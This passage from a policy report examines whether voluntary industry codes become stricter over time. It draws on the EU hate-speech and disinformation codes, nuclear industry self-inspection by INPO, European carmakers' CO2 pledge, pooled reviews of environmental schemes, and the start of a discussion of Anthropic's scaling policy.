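The hate-speech code is older and much narrower. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed it with the Commission in May 2016, and others joined later, including Instagram in 2018 and TikTok in 2020. The companies' main commitment is to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours.

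The European Commission tests this by having organisations flag real posts. Its *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) describes the seventh round, in which 36 organisations in 21 countries spent about six weeks in spring 2022 looking for posts they believed broke their national laws against hate speech. They reported 3,634 posts and recorded how quickly the company responded, whether it removed the post and whether it told them its decision. They sent 2,765 reports through channels open to everyone and 869 through channels reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports a company treats as more reliable.

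The share of flagged posts that the three largest early signatories removed changed as follows. Dates are those the Commission gives for each round.

| Round | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28.3% | 48.5% | 19.1% |
| May 2017 | 66.5% | 66.0% | 37.4% |
| January 2018 | 79.8% | 75.0% | 45.7% |
| February 2019 | 82.4% | 85.4% | 43.5% |
| June 2020 | 87.6% | 79.7% | 35.9% |
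| October 2021 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| November 2022 | 69.1% | 90.4% | 45.4% |

Facebook's removal rate tripled in less than four years, although the code's wording did not change. Regular public comparison may have helped, as Sabel and colleagues would predict. But governments could also pass their own laws on removing such posts, as Germany did in 2017, so the code may not account for the whole increase.

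Performance then fell. The figures below cover all the companies tested, and those for 2025 come from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 71% | 62.5% | 63.6% | 60.6% |
| Reviewed within 24 hours | 90.4% | 81% | 64.4% | 57.7% |

Review speed fell much further than removals did. In 2022, TikTok was the only company to review reports faster than the year before. The European Commission noted that every company was still on target, because the code only requires them to review a majority of reports within 24 hours. In 2020 the companies had been far above that level, and a ratchet like the one Sabel and colleagues proposed would have raised the requirement to match. The threshold did not change, so companies could become much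 slower and still comply.

A revised version of the code became part of the Digital Services Act framework on 20 January 2025. In the first test of the revised code, in November and December 2025, 41 organisations in 24 countries submitted 3,356 reports. X was among the platforms tested, although it had left the disinformation code two years earlier. The results were slightly worse than in 2022. One round within a year of the revision is too little to judge its effect, but the decline had not reversed.

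### What test flagging misses

Yearly results can depend heavily on which posts the organisations happen to flag. YouTube's removal rate fell from 79.7% to 58.8% and then rose to 90.4% in consecutive rounds, though its policies probably did not change that much. The average also depends on how many reports each company receives. In 2022 about 30% of reports concerned Twitter, which removed the smallest share, so flagging fewer tweets would have raised the average even if every company had behaved the same way.

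The tests also depend on the flaggers being right about the law. In 2022 Facebook disputed 15.5% of the reports it received, and Instagram 16.4%. Digital Watch's *EU monitoring highlights platform performance under revised hate speech code* says companies disputed a significant share of the 2025 reports or classed them as errors, partly because some organisations had used the wrong reporting channels. A falling removal rate could therefore mean that companies are careless, that they are reading the law more carefully, or that flaggers are choosing more doubtful cases. This doesn't affect the figures for speed, since a company can review a doubtful report as quickly as any other.

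Companies remove a smaller share of the posts reported by ordinary users than the averages suggest. In 2022 the removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher for posts reported through the trusted channels, up from 13.5 points a year earlier. Given the number of reports sent through each channel, this implies rates of roughly 83% for trusted flaggers and 58% for everyone else. The difference in treatment may be larger, because organisations often used the trusted channel to report a post again after the company had ignored their first, anonymous report.

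In 2025 digiQ, a Slovak organisation, found the same divide in its own monitoring. *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, from INACH, gives a removal rate of more than 85% for illegal posts reported through expert channels. When digiQ reported posts to Facebook as an ordinary user, it waited a median of 41 days for a decision. TikTok decided in half an hour but left nearly 80% of the posts online, so speed alone is a poor measure of performance.

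Finally, flagging can't measure how much hate speech there is, how much of it nobody reports, or how many lawful posts a company removes by mistake. A platform that deleted everything anyone complained about would get a perfect score for removals. Appeals provide a partial check. Euronews (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, found that platforms had failed to enforce their own rules in more than two-thirds of its hate-speech decisions. But people appeal when they think a platform has made a mistake, so that figure is weak evidence about platforms' decisions in general.

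### Did the law rescue the codes or weaken them?

This history can be read as showing that voluntary codes stalled until they gained legal backing. The disinformation code supports that reading on verification, since its signatories promised an outside review in 2018 and didn't deliver it, and outside audits became compulsory only when the code gained legal standing. The hate-speech code doesn't yet support it, because reviews were slower in the first test after recognition than in the last one before.

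The other reading is that companies promised less because their promises were about to have legal consequences. They cut their commitments while applying for recognition, just before auditors could begin checking those commitments. LinkedIn gave "auditing challenges" as a reason for dropping several measures, and complained that terms like "media literacy" and "critical thinking" were too vague. Microsoft's advertising service withdrew from a measure that would have given independent auditors access to its data.

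This would make sense for the companies even if they had been sincere in 2022. Before a law passes, a strict code may help pre-empt or soften it. Once the law exists, regulators may hold a company to whatever it has promised, so it has reason to make only promises it is sure it can prove it has kept.

American politics could also explain the cuts. The Commission published the new lists two days after Donald Trump returned to office, when his allies were attacking fact-checking as censorship. If politics had been the main cause, Meta would probably have cut the most, since it had just ended its American fact-checking programme. Instead, Meta cut the least, and Microsoft, which had made no such announcement, cut the most. But Meta left itself room to cut more later, so this is only modest evidence that audits mattered more than politics.

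Comparing the two codes suggests that legal force alone did not make companies retreat. The hate-speech code gained recognition in the same week that the platforms' new lists on disinformation appeared, and Agence Europe found it paradoxical that platforms were accepting one code while backing away from the other. One difference is that the hate speech covered by the code is already illegal. A platform that left would still have to deal with reports of it, so staying in added little work. Most disinformation is legal, and the disinformation code asked platforms to pay for fact-checking and research that no law specifically required. The hate-speech code was also easy to satisfy, as its 24-hour threshold shows.

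In the disinformation code, commitments to take part in the task force fell by only 5%, and those on monitoring the code by 19%, while those on fact-checking, political advertising and support for research each fell by more than half. Some of these cuts reflect new laws on the same subjects. No new law replaced the fact-checking commitments, so there the companies gave up an expensive promise while keeping many that cost little, much as members of the Canadian mining programme did.

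Companies could still do more under fewer commitments if audits make them keep those commitments. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that platforms carried out half of the 77 measures they each accepted on average in 2022. To carry out the same number of the 53 they accepted in 2025, they would have to comply with about 73%. The first audits should give some idea of the real rate, unless the companies set their own benchmarks so low that they could not fail.

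## Historical case studies: nuclear power and car emissions

American nuclear operators have been inspected by their peers for more than forty years, while also answering to a government regulator. They are the standard example of self-regulation that became strict, and people have proposed copying their system for offshore drilling and for AI. European carmakers promised in 1998 to cut the carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars, but they missed their target and a law replaced the voluntary commitment.

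A detailed history can show the order of events, the motives people gave, and how a code changed what a company did, but not how often codes turn out that way. These two cases are also well known because of how they ended, so they may not be typical.

### Why the nuclear industry began policing itself

In March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted. Utility executives later told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that they had treated safety as a matter of complying with regulations before the accident, but that within two months many of them saw the need for an organization through which they could help one another with safety. That autumn, a presidential commission on the accident called for strict government standards and said the industry should also set and police its own. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)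 in December.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known account, describes each utility before the accident as an "island unto itself". Afterwards, the utilities' leaders understood that one badly run plant could put them all out of business, an extreme form of the shared-reputation problem. The threat was already visible in the order books. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) reports that companies ordered 237 nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978, and that the industry lost billions of dollars when 97 were later cancelled.

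### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

The fullest public description of INPO comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which in 2011 considered INPO as a model for the oil industry. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site, where its work included watching operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO matched industry salaries, so it didn't have the government's difficulty hiring inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

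INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner, before a larger audience, INPO named only the plants with a 1. Other companies might then lend a struggling plant some of their staff.

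Sites with good grades also paid less for insurance against plant damage, which utilities buy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they jointly own. The insurer required any utility that left INPO to show that it had arranged equivalent oversight, though none had ever left. In 2011 the insurer could read the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies. By 2025, according to INPO's account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), members had instructed INPO to give the insurer copies of its evaluation reports.

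If a utility doesn't respond, INPO can take the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. These are the lower levels of an enforcement pyramid like the one Ayres and Braithwaite described. At the upper levels, the NRC can fine a plant or close it. INPO has also committed to making sure the NRC learns of a violation of federal rules if the utility fails to report it.

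INPO acquired these powers gradually. It began inspections a few years after it was founded. It published principles on safety culture in 2004 and replaced them in 2012 with a document it developed with the NRC and the industry's international association. It has monitored plants continuously since 2014. In 2024 it issued new standards on workers' proficiency and on resilience to events such as extreme weather. When an accident or a bad trend has general lessons, INPO can issue recommendations that every member must follow.

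Many of these additions came decades after Three Mile Island, and INPO presents them as responses to operating problems rather than to pending laws. They are fairly good evidence against the view that firms tighten a code only when threatened with new legislation, although the NRC kept its existing powers throughout.

INPO has also made some inspections lighter. Since 2021, it has alternated full reviews with visits whose size depends on the plant's performance, and the basic team for these visits has only four people. INPO wanted to spend more time on the plants most likely to decline and reduce the burden on the best performers. The change could weaken verification if the data misses much of what inspectors used to see.

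### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom is a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that Philadelphia Electric ran in the 1980s. According to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984 and described the problems as longstanding. INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters to the company. The NRC had fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984, and it found no sign in its June 1986 review that management was improving operations.

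On 24 March 1987, the NRC's regional office received information that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room. A week later the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reports an NRC official's testimony that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators had once all dozed at the same time.

The Oil Spill Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. But the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) traces the order to information the regional office received on 24 March. The NRC's version seems more likely, at least for the immediate cause, because INPO had known about the plant's decline for more than two years and the reactors had kept running.

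INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart and submitted a recovery plan, which a panel convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. On 11 January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a letter about the plant's "serious performance problems". John Austin, the president of Philadelphia Electric, forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January with a covering letter saying the company believed Pate's letter raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988), and he resigned five days later.

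Three Mile Island Alert links his resignation to criticism from INPO, which called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". But the company also faced pressure from Pennsylvania's governor, who had petitioned the NRC for public hearings a week earlier, and from the shutdown, which had reportedly cost it $58 million. Later that year the NRC imposed a $1.25 million fine, its largest up to then, and its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) blamed corporate as well as plant management. The NRC did not allow a restart until April 1989, when it voted 3 to 0 in favor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

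The episode made INPO's reputation within the industry. According to the Oil Spill Commission, this was when utilities learned that INPO had "a great deal of clout". INPO spotted the decline early, but private pressure failed for more than two years. INPO helped to remove the company's leaders only after the regulator had closed the plant and the company needed permission to reopen it.

### Did the plants become safer?

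American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. INPO reports that at the end of 2024 the median plant was capable of producing more than 93%, and that radiation doses and industrial accident rates were near record lows. The Oil Spill Commission also reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and INPO says the industry is struggling to meet a target of halving serious events from their 2021 level.

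These figures can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. Both bodies worked on the same plants in the same years, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Every company with a licence to run a commercial reactor has belonged to INPO continuously, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as studies of Responsible Care did. Output rose most in the 1990s, well after INPO's inspections began. At that time, several states were opening their electricity markets to competition, which gave utilities a new reason to keep their reactors running. Some weak plants also closed for good, which raised the average.

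Output is also an imperfect measure of safety. A plant that rarely breaks down is probably well run, but managers can also raise output by keeping a reactor running when they should stop and inspect it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time. INPO says it began a programme of inspections for this sort of damage in 2003.

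The absence of another meltdown is only weak evidence that INPO made reactors safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reactor had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a severe accident every year without INPO and a 1 in 10,000 chance with it. A hundred reactors running for forty years would have about a 45% chance of avoiding a severe accident at the higher risk and a 67% chance at the lower one. An accident-free record would therefore be only about one and a half times as likely if INPO had halved the risk as if it had done nothing.

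The Oil Spill Commission concluded that INPO "does appear to have helped". The Peach Bottom case supports this better than the averages do, because we can trace what happened at each step. Inspectors found a problem, experts from other utilities rejected the company's remedy, and the company's leaders lost their jobs.

### Ratings that the public can't see

INPO doesn't publish its grades or reports, and members promise to keep them confidential and to try to keep them out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff will speak frankly about weaknesses only if they trust that outsiders won't use what they say. Staff do have good reason to say nothing to an inspector if they expect to be quoted in court after an accident.

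But secrecy also protects the company being inspected. People living near Peach Bottom could not read INPO's December 1984 findings at the time. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO and the NRC inspected some plants with too little rigour and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders can't settle the matter because they don't have each plant's grades. In 2011, 80 to 90% of sites had a 1 or a 2, which could mean that nearly every plant was good or that the inspectors were generous. With each plant's grades and a list of later incidents, a researcher could test whether badly graded plants later had more trouble.

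Confidentiality seems to have done less damage than one might expect, probably because the people who could punish a plant still learned about its performance. Rival executives and the insurer saw the grades, and the NRC heard about serious problems. European carmakers' progress, by contrast, was public.

### The carmakers' promise of 1998

In 1995, the European Commission adopted a strategy for reducing CO2 emissions from cars. It relied on better information for buyers, taxes that favoured efficient cars, and voluntary commitments from the industry. In 1998, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) committed to reducing the average emissions of its members' new cars from 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 g in 2008, a cut of 25%. Japanese and Korean manufacturers promised to reach the same level by 2009.

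The agreement was more precise than most voluntary codes. DieselNet's *EU* page lists an intermediate target of 165 to 170 g by 2003, a standard laboratory test for measuring emissions, and a possible further cut to 120 g by 2012. But the target applied to the association's members collectively. No company had to deliver a specific share of the cut, so none could be shown to have broken the agreement, and each could free ride on the others.

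For some years the agreement looked successful. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) reports that average emissions fell by 11.8% between 1995 and 2003, to about 164 g, slightly better than the intermediate target. But emissions had fallen by less than 3 g a year, and carmakers needed cuts of nearly 5 g a year to reach 140 g on time. The intermediate target was too easy to show that they were likely to miss the final one.

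The figures in the table for 2006 and for the years after 2008 come from the European Environment Agency, rounded to the nearest gram.

| Year | Average for new cars (g/km) | Target in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 186 | None |
| 2003 | 164 | Voluntary: 165–170 |
| 2006 | 161 | Voluntary: 140 by 2008 |
| 2008 | 153.5 | Voluntary: 140 |
| 2010 | 140 | Binding: 130 by 2015 |
| 2015 | 120 | Binding: 130 |
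| 2019 | 122 | Binding: 130 |
| 2020 | 108 | Binding: 95, being phased in |

Small differences between years mean little. The 2008 average, for example, includes Japanese and Korean makers, which had another year to meet their target, and the European Commission (2009) cautions that changes in method may have caused breaks in the series. The Commission had also stopped adjusting the results by 0.7% to allow for a change in the test. That adjustment is worth about 1 g, whereas the industry missed its target by more than 13 g, having delivered about 70% of the cut it promised.

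Part of that came late and under pressure. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, notes that it was clear by 2006 that carmakers would miss the target. In 2008 they released more efficient models, which the group attributes to the coming law, record oil prices and new CO2-based taxes. The best results under the voluntary agreement may therefore owe a good deal to the law that was about to replace it.

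### The law that replaced the agreement

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a binding average of 130 g of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, phased in from 2012 to 2015. Carmakers had to reach that average through better engines and other vehicle technology, while additional measures were supposed to cut emissions to 120 g. Each manufacturer had its own limit, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay for every gram above it. Because the law had superseded the associations' promises, the European Commission stopped monitoring progress towards them. No carmaker paid a penalty for missing the voluntary 2008 target.

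After this, official emissions fell much faster, by almost 5 g a year between 2008 and 2015. They reached 140 g two years late, then fell well below the 130 g limit. Once that limit had been met, and before the next one took effect, the average rose slowly. It dropped sharply in 2020, when the stricter limit began to apply and sales of electric cars jumped. Fuel prices, taxes and a recession also affected what people bought, so the law didn't cause the whole reduction, but the timing of the rise and the later drop is hard to explain without it.

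Much of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official results with drivers' fuel records and found that new cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. Applying those percentages to the official averages gives roughly 185 g on the road in 2001 and 170 g in 2015, a fall of about 8%, compared with 29% in the official figure.

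The regulation measured emissions with the same test as the voluntary agreement. Carmakers had learned to do well in that test, for instance by using low-resistance tyres and taking advantage of generous tolerances, and fines then made a good result more valuable. Europe began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017. Legislators save time by adopting the methods of a voluntary code, but they may adopt its faults too. The Oil Spill Commission found the same problem in American offshore drilling, where the regulator had built its rules on industry standards that one industry representative said expressed the "lowest common denominator".

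### What the nuclear industry had and the carmakers lacked

| | INPO | The carmakers' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to meet the standard | Each plant | All members on average |
| Who checked | Visiting experts, mostly from other utilities | The European Commission, using official test data |
| Who saw the results | Chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the NRC | Everyone |
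| Cost of failing | Embarrassment in front of peers, higher premiums, pressure on the board | Bad publicity and, eventually, a law |
| Power of the regulator while the code was running | Could fine or close any plant | No binding limit on CO2 to enforce |
| Who ran it | A body that doesn't lobby | Trade associations |

The carmakers were more open than the nuclear industry and had a clear numerical target, which reformers often ask for in voluntary codes. But no single carmaker was responsible for meeting the target, and there was no penalty for missing it. INPO, by contrast, could identify whose plant was failing, and a utility that ignored it risked higher costs and trouble with the NRC.

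One badly run nuclear plant could ruin every utility, whereas a carmaker that sold cars with poor fuel economy might even take customers from its rivals. Much of what INPO asked for also paid for itself, because a reactor with fewer breakdowns sells more electricity. A carmaker that fitted a more efficient engine had to recover the cost from buyers who might have preferred a bigger car. The utilities' shared risk and financial return probably made strict oversight much easier for them to accept, and a better-written code could not have created the same conditions for carmakers.

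They may not last in the nuclear industry either. INPO had 22 members in 2025, few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, and most members had run reactors for decades. Start-ups now want to build small reactors of new designs. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, Place, who speaks for INPO, says INPO has had little communication with some of these start-ups.

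We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most. Comparing codes within one industry helps a little, because the companies are similar. American electric utilities that opposed rules on toxic ash from coal-fired power stations offered a voluntary action plan instead, and the federal environmental regulator held off on regulating. In December 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, was also a member of INPO.

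## Reviews that pool many voluntary schemes

Reviews that pool many schemes come closer to a base rate than the histories of nuclear power and car emissions, which are two cases among thousands. That base rate is the share of all voluntary codes that tighten. Estimating it would require a record of how strict each code was at several dates, which the main reviews don't have. They measure whether schemes met their targets, or whether members did better than non-members, so they are better evidence of how much voluntary schemes achieve than of whether their rules get stricter.

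### Small average effects

In 2003 the OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* concluded from new case studies that the environmental effectiveness of such schemes was "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low". Many OECD member governments ran voluntary schemes, so the organisation had no obvious reason to be harsh.

Later reviews quantify this. The economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer edited *Reality Check* (2007), a book of case studies. In *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, they explain that they chose seven "prominent examples" out of thousands. Darnall and Sides (2008) statistically combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. The largest review is *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), by the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity. *The Evidence Base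 for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* covers labels for goods whose producers meet environmental or social standards.

| Review | Size | Selection | Measure of success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgenstern and Pizer | 7 programmes | Prominent examples | Pollution or energy use, compared with what would have happened anyway | Effects of 0–28%, but 0–10% for energy programmes |
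| Darnall and Sides | 9 studies of American programmes | Earlier quantitative studies | Members' improvement compared with non-members' | No significant advantage for members |
| RSPB | 161 schemes | Web searches | Targets met, ambition of targets, share of firms taking part | 82% scored low on at least one |
| *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* | 37 studies, 14 with credible methods | Studies of certification | Environmental or social and economic benefits | 6 of the 14 found benefits |

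The 28% came from 33/50, a US government programme that asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Releases fell by much more than both goals. But Resources for the Future's *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, an article drawn from the book, notes that laws were already forcing some of the cuts. One study that left out two chemicals controlled by an international treaty on the ozone layer found that joining 33/50 led to higher emissions.

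Energy programmes typically achieved reductions of about 5%. The weakest American one, Climate Wise, let companies choose their own actions to reduce greenhouse gases. It had little or no effect on members' fuel use and slightly increased their electricity use, and after two years no effect was detectable. Morgenstern and Pizer treat 5% as close to the limit of what such programmes can do, though they don't dismiss it. Some countries' first commitments under the Kyoto climate treaty required roughly the same reduction. Both were senior fellows at Resources for the Future, a research institute that takes no institutional position on policy. Their sample of seven is small, and one case was a set of programmes advising Californian households on saving energy, which has little bearing on codes for firms.

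Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list eleven studies of voluntary environmental programmes, of which five found a benefit, four found none and two found that members did worse. Khanna and Damon found a benefit and Vidovic and Khanna did not, although both pairs studied the same programme, 33/50. Because the list counts studies rather than programmes, it does not show that five programmes in eleven work.

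### How the RSPB scored 161 schemes

The RSPB searched the web for phrases like "voluntary agreement" and "industry self-regulation", then looked for information on how each scheme had performed. It kept the 161 schemes with enough information. Only 47 were British, and 58% came from the European Union, including Britain. About two-thirds dealt with environmental problems, and the rest with matters such as advertising and safety.

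It scored each scheme low, medium or high on up to three questions:

- Did the scheme meet its targets? Meeting half of them or fewer counted as low. For codes of conduct, the RSPB used the rate of compliance.
- Were the targets ambitious? Targets that asked for no more than firms would have done anyway, or too little to achieve the government's aim, counted as low.
- How many firms took part? Half of the relevant firms or fewer counted as low.

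All three matter because a good score on one can hide a bad score on another. The RSPB cites the International Food and Beverage Alliance, whose members promised to restrict their advertising to children. Monitors the alliance commissioned found compliance above 90%, yet children's exposure to advertising for unhealthy products fell only slightly. Members sold a fairly small share of the world's packaged food. Under the pledges, a television programme also typically counted as children's only if at least 35 to 50% of its audience was under 12, which leaves out many programmes that children watch.

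The RSPB scored 64% of the schemes low on meeting targets, 78% on ambition and 57% on participation. The combined figure of 82% scoring low on at least one measure is probably an underestimate, because the RSPB could answer all three questions for only 16% of the schemes, or about 26. Just one of those 26 avoided a low score. That result is weaker evidence against the schemes than it seems, because even if the three scores were unrelated, these rates would leave only about 3% of schemes without a low score. A scheme could also fail just because 45% of firms had joined it, however strict its rules were.

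The scoring also leaves room for judgement. The RSPB treated a target as met if the outcome came within 10% of it. European carmakers' average emissions in 2008 were 9.6% above their voluntary target, so they would pass if the 10% is measured against the target itself, but fail if it is measured against the cut they had promised.

The RSPB campaigns for laws that protect wildlife, and it used these results to argue against the British government's principle that new regulation should be a last resort. Three academics reviewed a draft. The review drew on press releases, newspaper articles and industry progress reports as well as academic papers, and did not grade their quality. Companies tend to report their own progress favourably and newspapers prefer to cover failures, so the review could make schemes look better or worse than they were. For most schemes, the RSPB couldn't tell whether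 the scheme had caused any change at all. The same problem prevented a 2013 review by Britain's environment department from reaching clear conclusions about effectiveness. Still, the RSPB's verdict is fairly close to those of the OECD and of Morgenstern and Pizer, who were not running a comparable campaign.

### Counting AI's soft law

The closest equivalent for AI is a count by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University of "soft law" programmes, which set expectations that governments can't directly enforce. According to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they found 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, and about 30% of these publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

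According to *Soft law 2.0*, an account of the same project, the definition of a mechanism was broad enough to include staff training, an internal committee or a budget, as well as third-party verification. The share of programmes that disclosed an outside check or a real sanction was therefore at most 30%, and probably much lower. Some programmes may also have had mechanisms that they didn't disclose.

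Principles, recommendations and strategies made up 79% of the 634 programmes, and only 16 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes, so most were unlike the codes that chemical companies or carmakers signed. Governments wrote more than a third. The researchers recorded what each document contained but did not measure whether anyone followed it. About 90% of the programmes dated from 2017 or later, so few had time to tighten before the count ended, which was well before the first frontier safety framework.

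The researchers had reasons to favour soft law. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) disclose that the project received money from the Charles Koch Foundation, and Marchant argued for soft law in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*. Their support for soft law makes the 30% figure more believable, because the figure gives the public less reason to trust it. In response, the researchers proposed that future programmes include incentives and ways to demonstrate compliance from the start, for example by making compliance a condition of getting insurance or research grants.

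### Which features go with better results

Legal backing has the best statistical support. The RSPB compared schemes that ran alongside regulations or financial incentives, or under a threat of regulation, with all the others. Of the backed schemes, 34% had no low scores on the questions the RSPB could answer, compared with 8% of the rest. Schemes under a threat of regulation scored about the same on average as those alongside actual regulations or incentives, as the threat model predicts if the threats were credible.

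The comparison is seriously limited, though, because the RSPB had information about backing for only 39% of the schemes and grouped the rest with those that had no backing. It called the result only indicative. Governments may also prefer to back schemes in industries where progress is easy. Even among schemes with backing, two-thirds scored low on at least one measure.

Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, reviewed research on voluntary environmental programmes and also found small effects. The better programmes depended on a threat of regulation and pressure from communities. Among the energy schemes in *Reality Check*, the British, Danish and Japanese programmes had the strongest incentives and the largest effects, but the difference was small. Incentives mattered more for getting firms to join. Britain's climate agreements, which ran alongside an energy tax, covered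 about 12,000 sites, nearly all of those eligible. Wide participation matters because a 5% cut at every firm adds up to more than a 7% cut at half of them.

Denmark offers the clearest example of a sanction. Energy-intensive firms got back almost all their green taxes if they agreed to an energy audit and carried out the measures that paid for themselves quickly enough. A firm that broke the agreement had to repay the whole rebate. Studies found reductions of 2 to 8%, though the study behind the higher figure covered few firms. The result was modest despite the serious sanction, perhaps because the agreements mainly required measures that were profitable anyway.

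The pooled evidence on independent verification is thin. The RSPB recommends independent verification, measurable targets, public reporting and sanctions, but it did not test whether schemes with those features scored better. Fewer than half of the credible certification studies found a benefit, and outside audits did not detectably improve Responsible Care members' emissions or accident record. Vidovic and colleagues cite researchers who blame voluntary programmes' failures on weak performance standards, which may also explain why checking alone achieves little.

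Measurable targets make failure visible, but a code can have them and still be easy to meet. In 1995, German industry promised to cut its fuel consumption by up to 20% from its 1987 level by 2005. It had fulfilled most of the commitments by 2000, which suggests they were easy.

### How often do codes tighten?

The German industry associations then made their goals stricter, under government pressure and to avoid compulsory rules. This is the one clear case of tightening in Morgenstern and Pizer's account. Researchers had enough historical data to check only one industry, cement. Its fuel efficiency improved at about the same rate under the pledge as over the previous two decades, so the cement makers seem to have carried on as before.

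One case in seven is not a usable base rate. Even if the other six never tightened and the seven were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true share of schemes that tighten anywhere from under 1% to 58%. The seven schemes were not a random sample, and the case studies were not designed to look for changes in the rules.

The scores in these reviews can't be used to measure tightening either, because a stricter code may score worse. Suppose a scheme sets a target of cutting pollution by 10% and its members achieve 10%. It then raises the target to 20% and they achieve 15%. Pollution has fallen further under the stricter target, but a reviewer who looks only at whether members met the target will record a success followed by a failure.

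The RSPB's scores for ambition are more useful, because they measure how demanding a scheme was at the time of the review. Of the roughly 48 schemes it could score, 22% reached a medium or high level. So at most 22% had begun with weak targets and tightened them to even a medium level, and the true share was presumably lower because some schemes were demanding from the start. Most schemes had had time to tighten, since at least 85% of the 161 began before 2010 and the review appeared in 2015.

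That ceiling applies only to the schemes in the sample. It also excludes codes that became stricter but remained inadequate, which would include many cases of gradual improvement. Unless it leads to a better law, a code that tightens but still requires too little has not yet achieved what the incrementalist argument depends on, though a defender of voluntary codes could reasonably reply that gradual improvement is all anyone promised.

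The RSPB found no significant difference in overall scores between schemes that began before 1990, in the 1990s and after 1999. If codes usually improved with age, one might expect the older schemes to score higher, although later ones could have caught up by copying them. Morgenstern and Pizer suggested that programmes can lose momentum over time as they grow, because the most cooperative firms join first and all firms make the most profitable changes early.

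A better estimate would have to start with a complete list of codes, which is hard to obtain. *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition* reports that in 2007 the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency found that counts of the agency's own voluntary programmes ranged from 54 to 133, depending on the source. If 20 of them had tightened, the rate would be 37% using the lower count and 15% using the higher one.

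## How the texts of frontier AI frameworks have changed

Developers publish the revisions to their frontier safety frameworks, and Anthropic also lists what it changed. The pooled reviews lacked such a record of successive versions. Comparing the versions shows whether the written promises became stricter, but not whether developers kept them.

### Anthropic's policy before version 3.0

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched levels of dangerous ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left the harder levels, ASL-4 and above, largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about models at those levels.

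Anthropic's policy was to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

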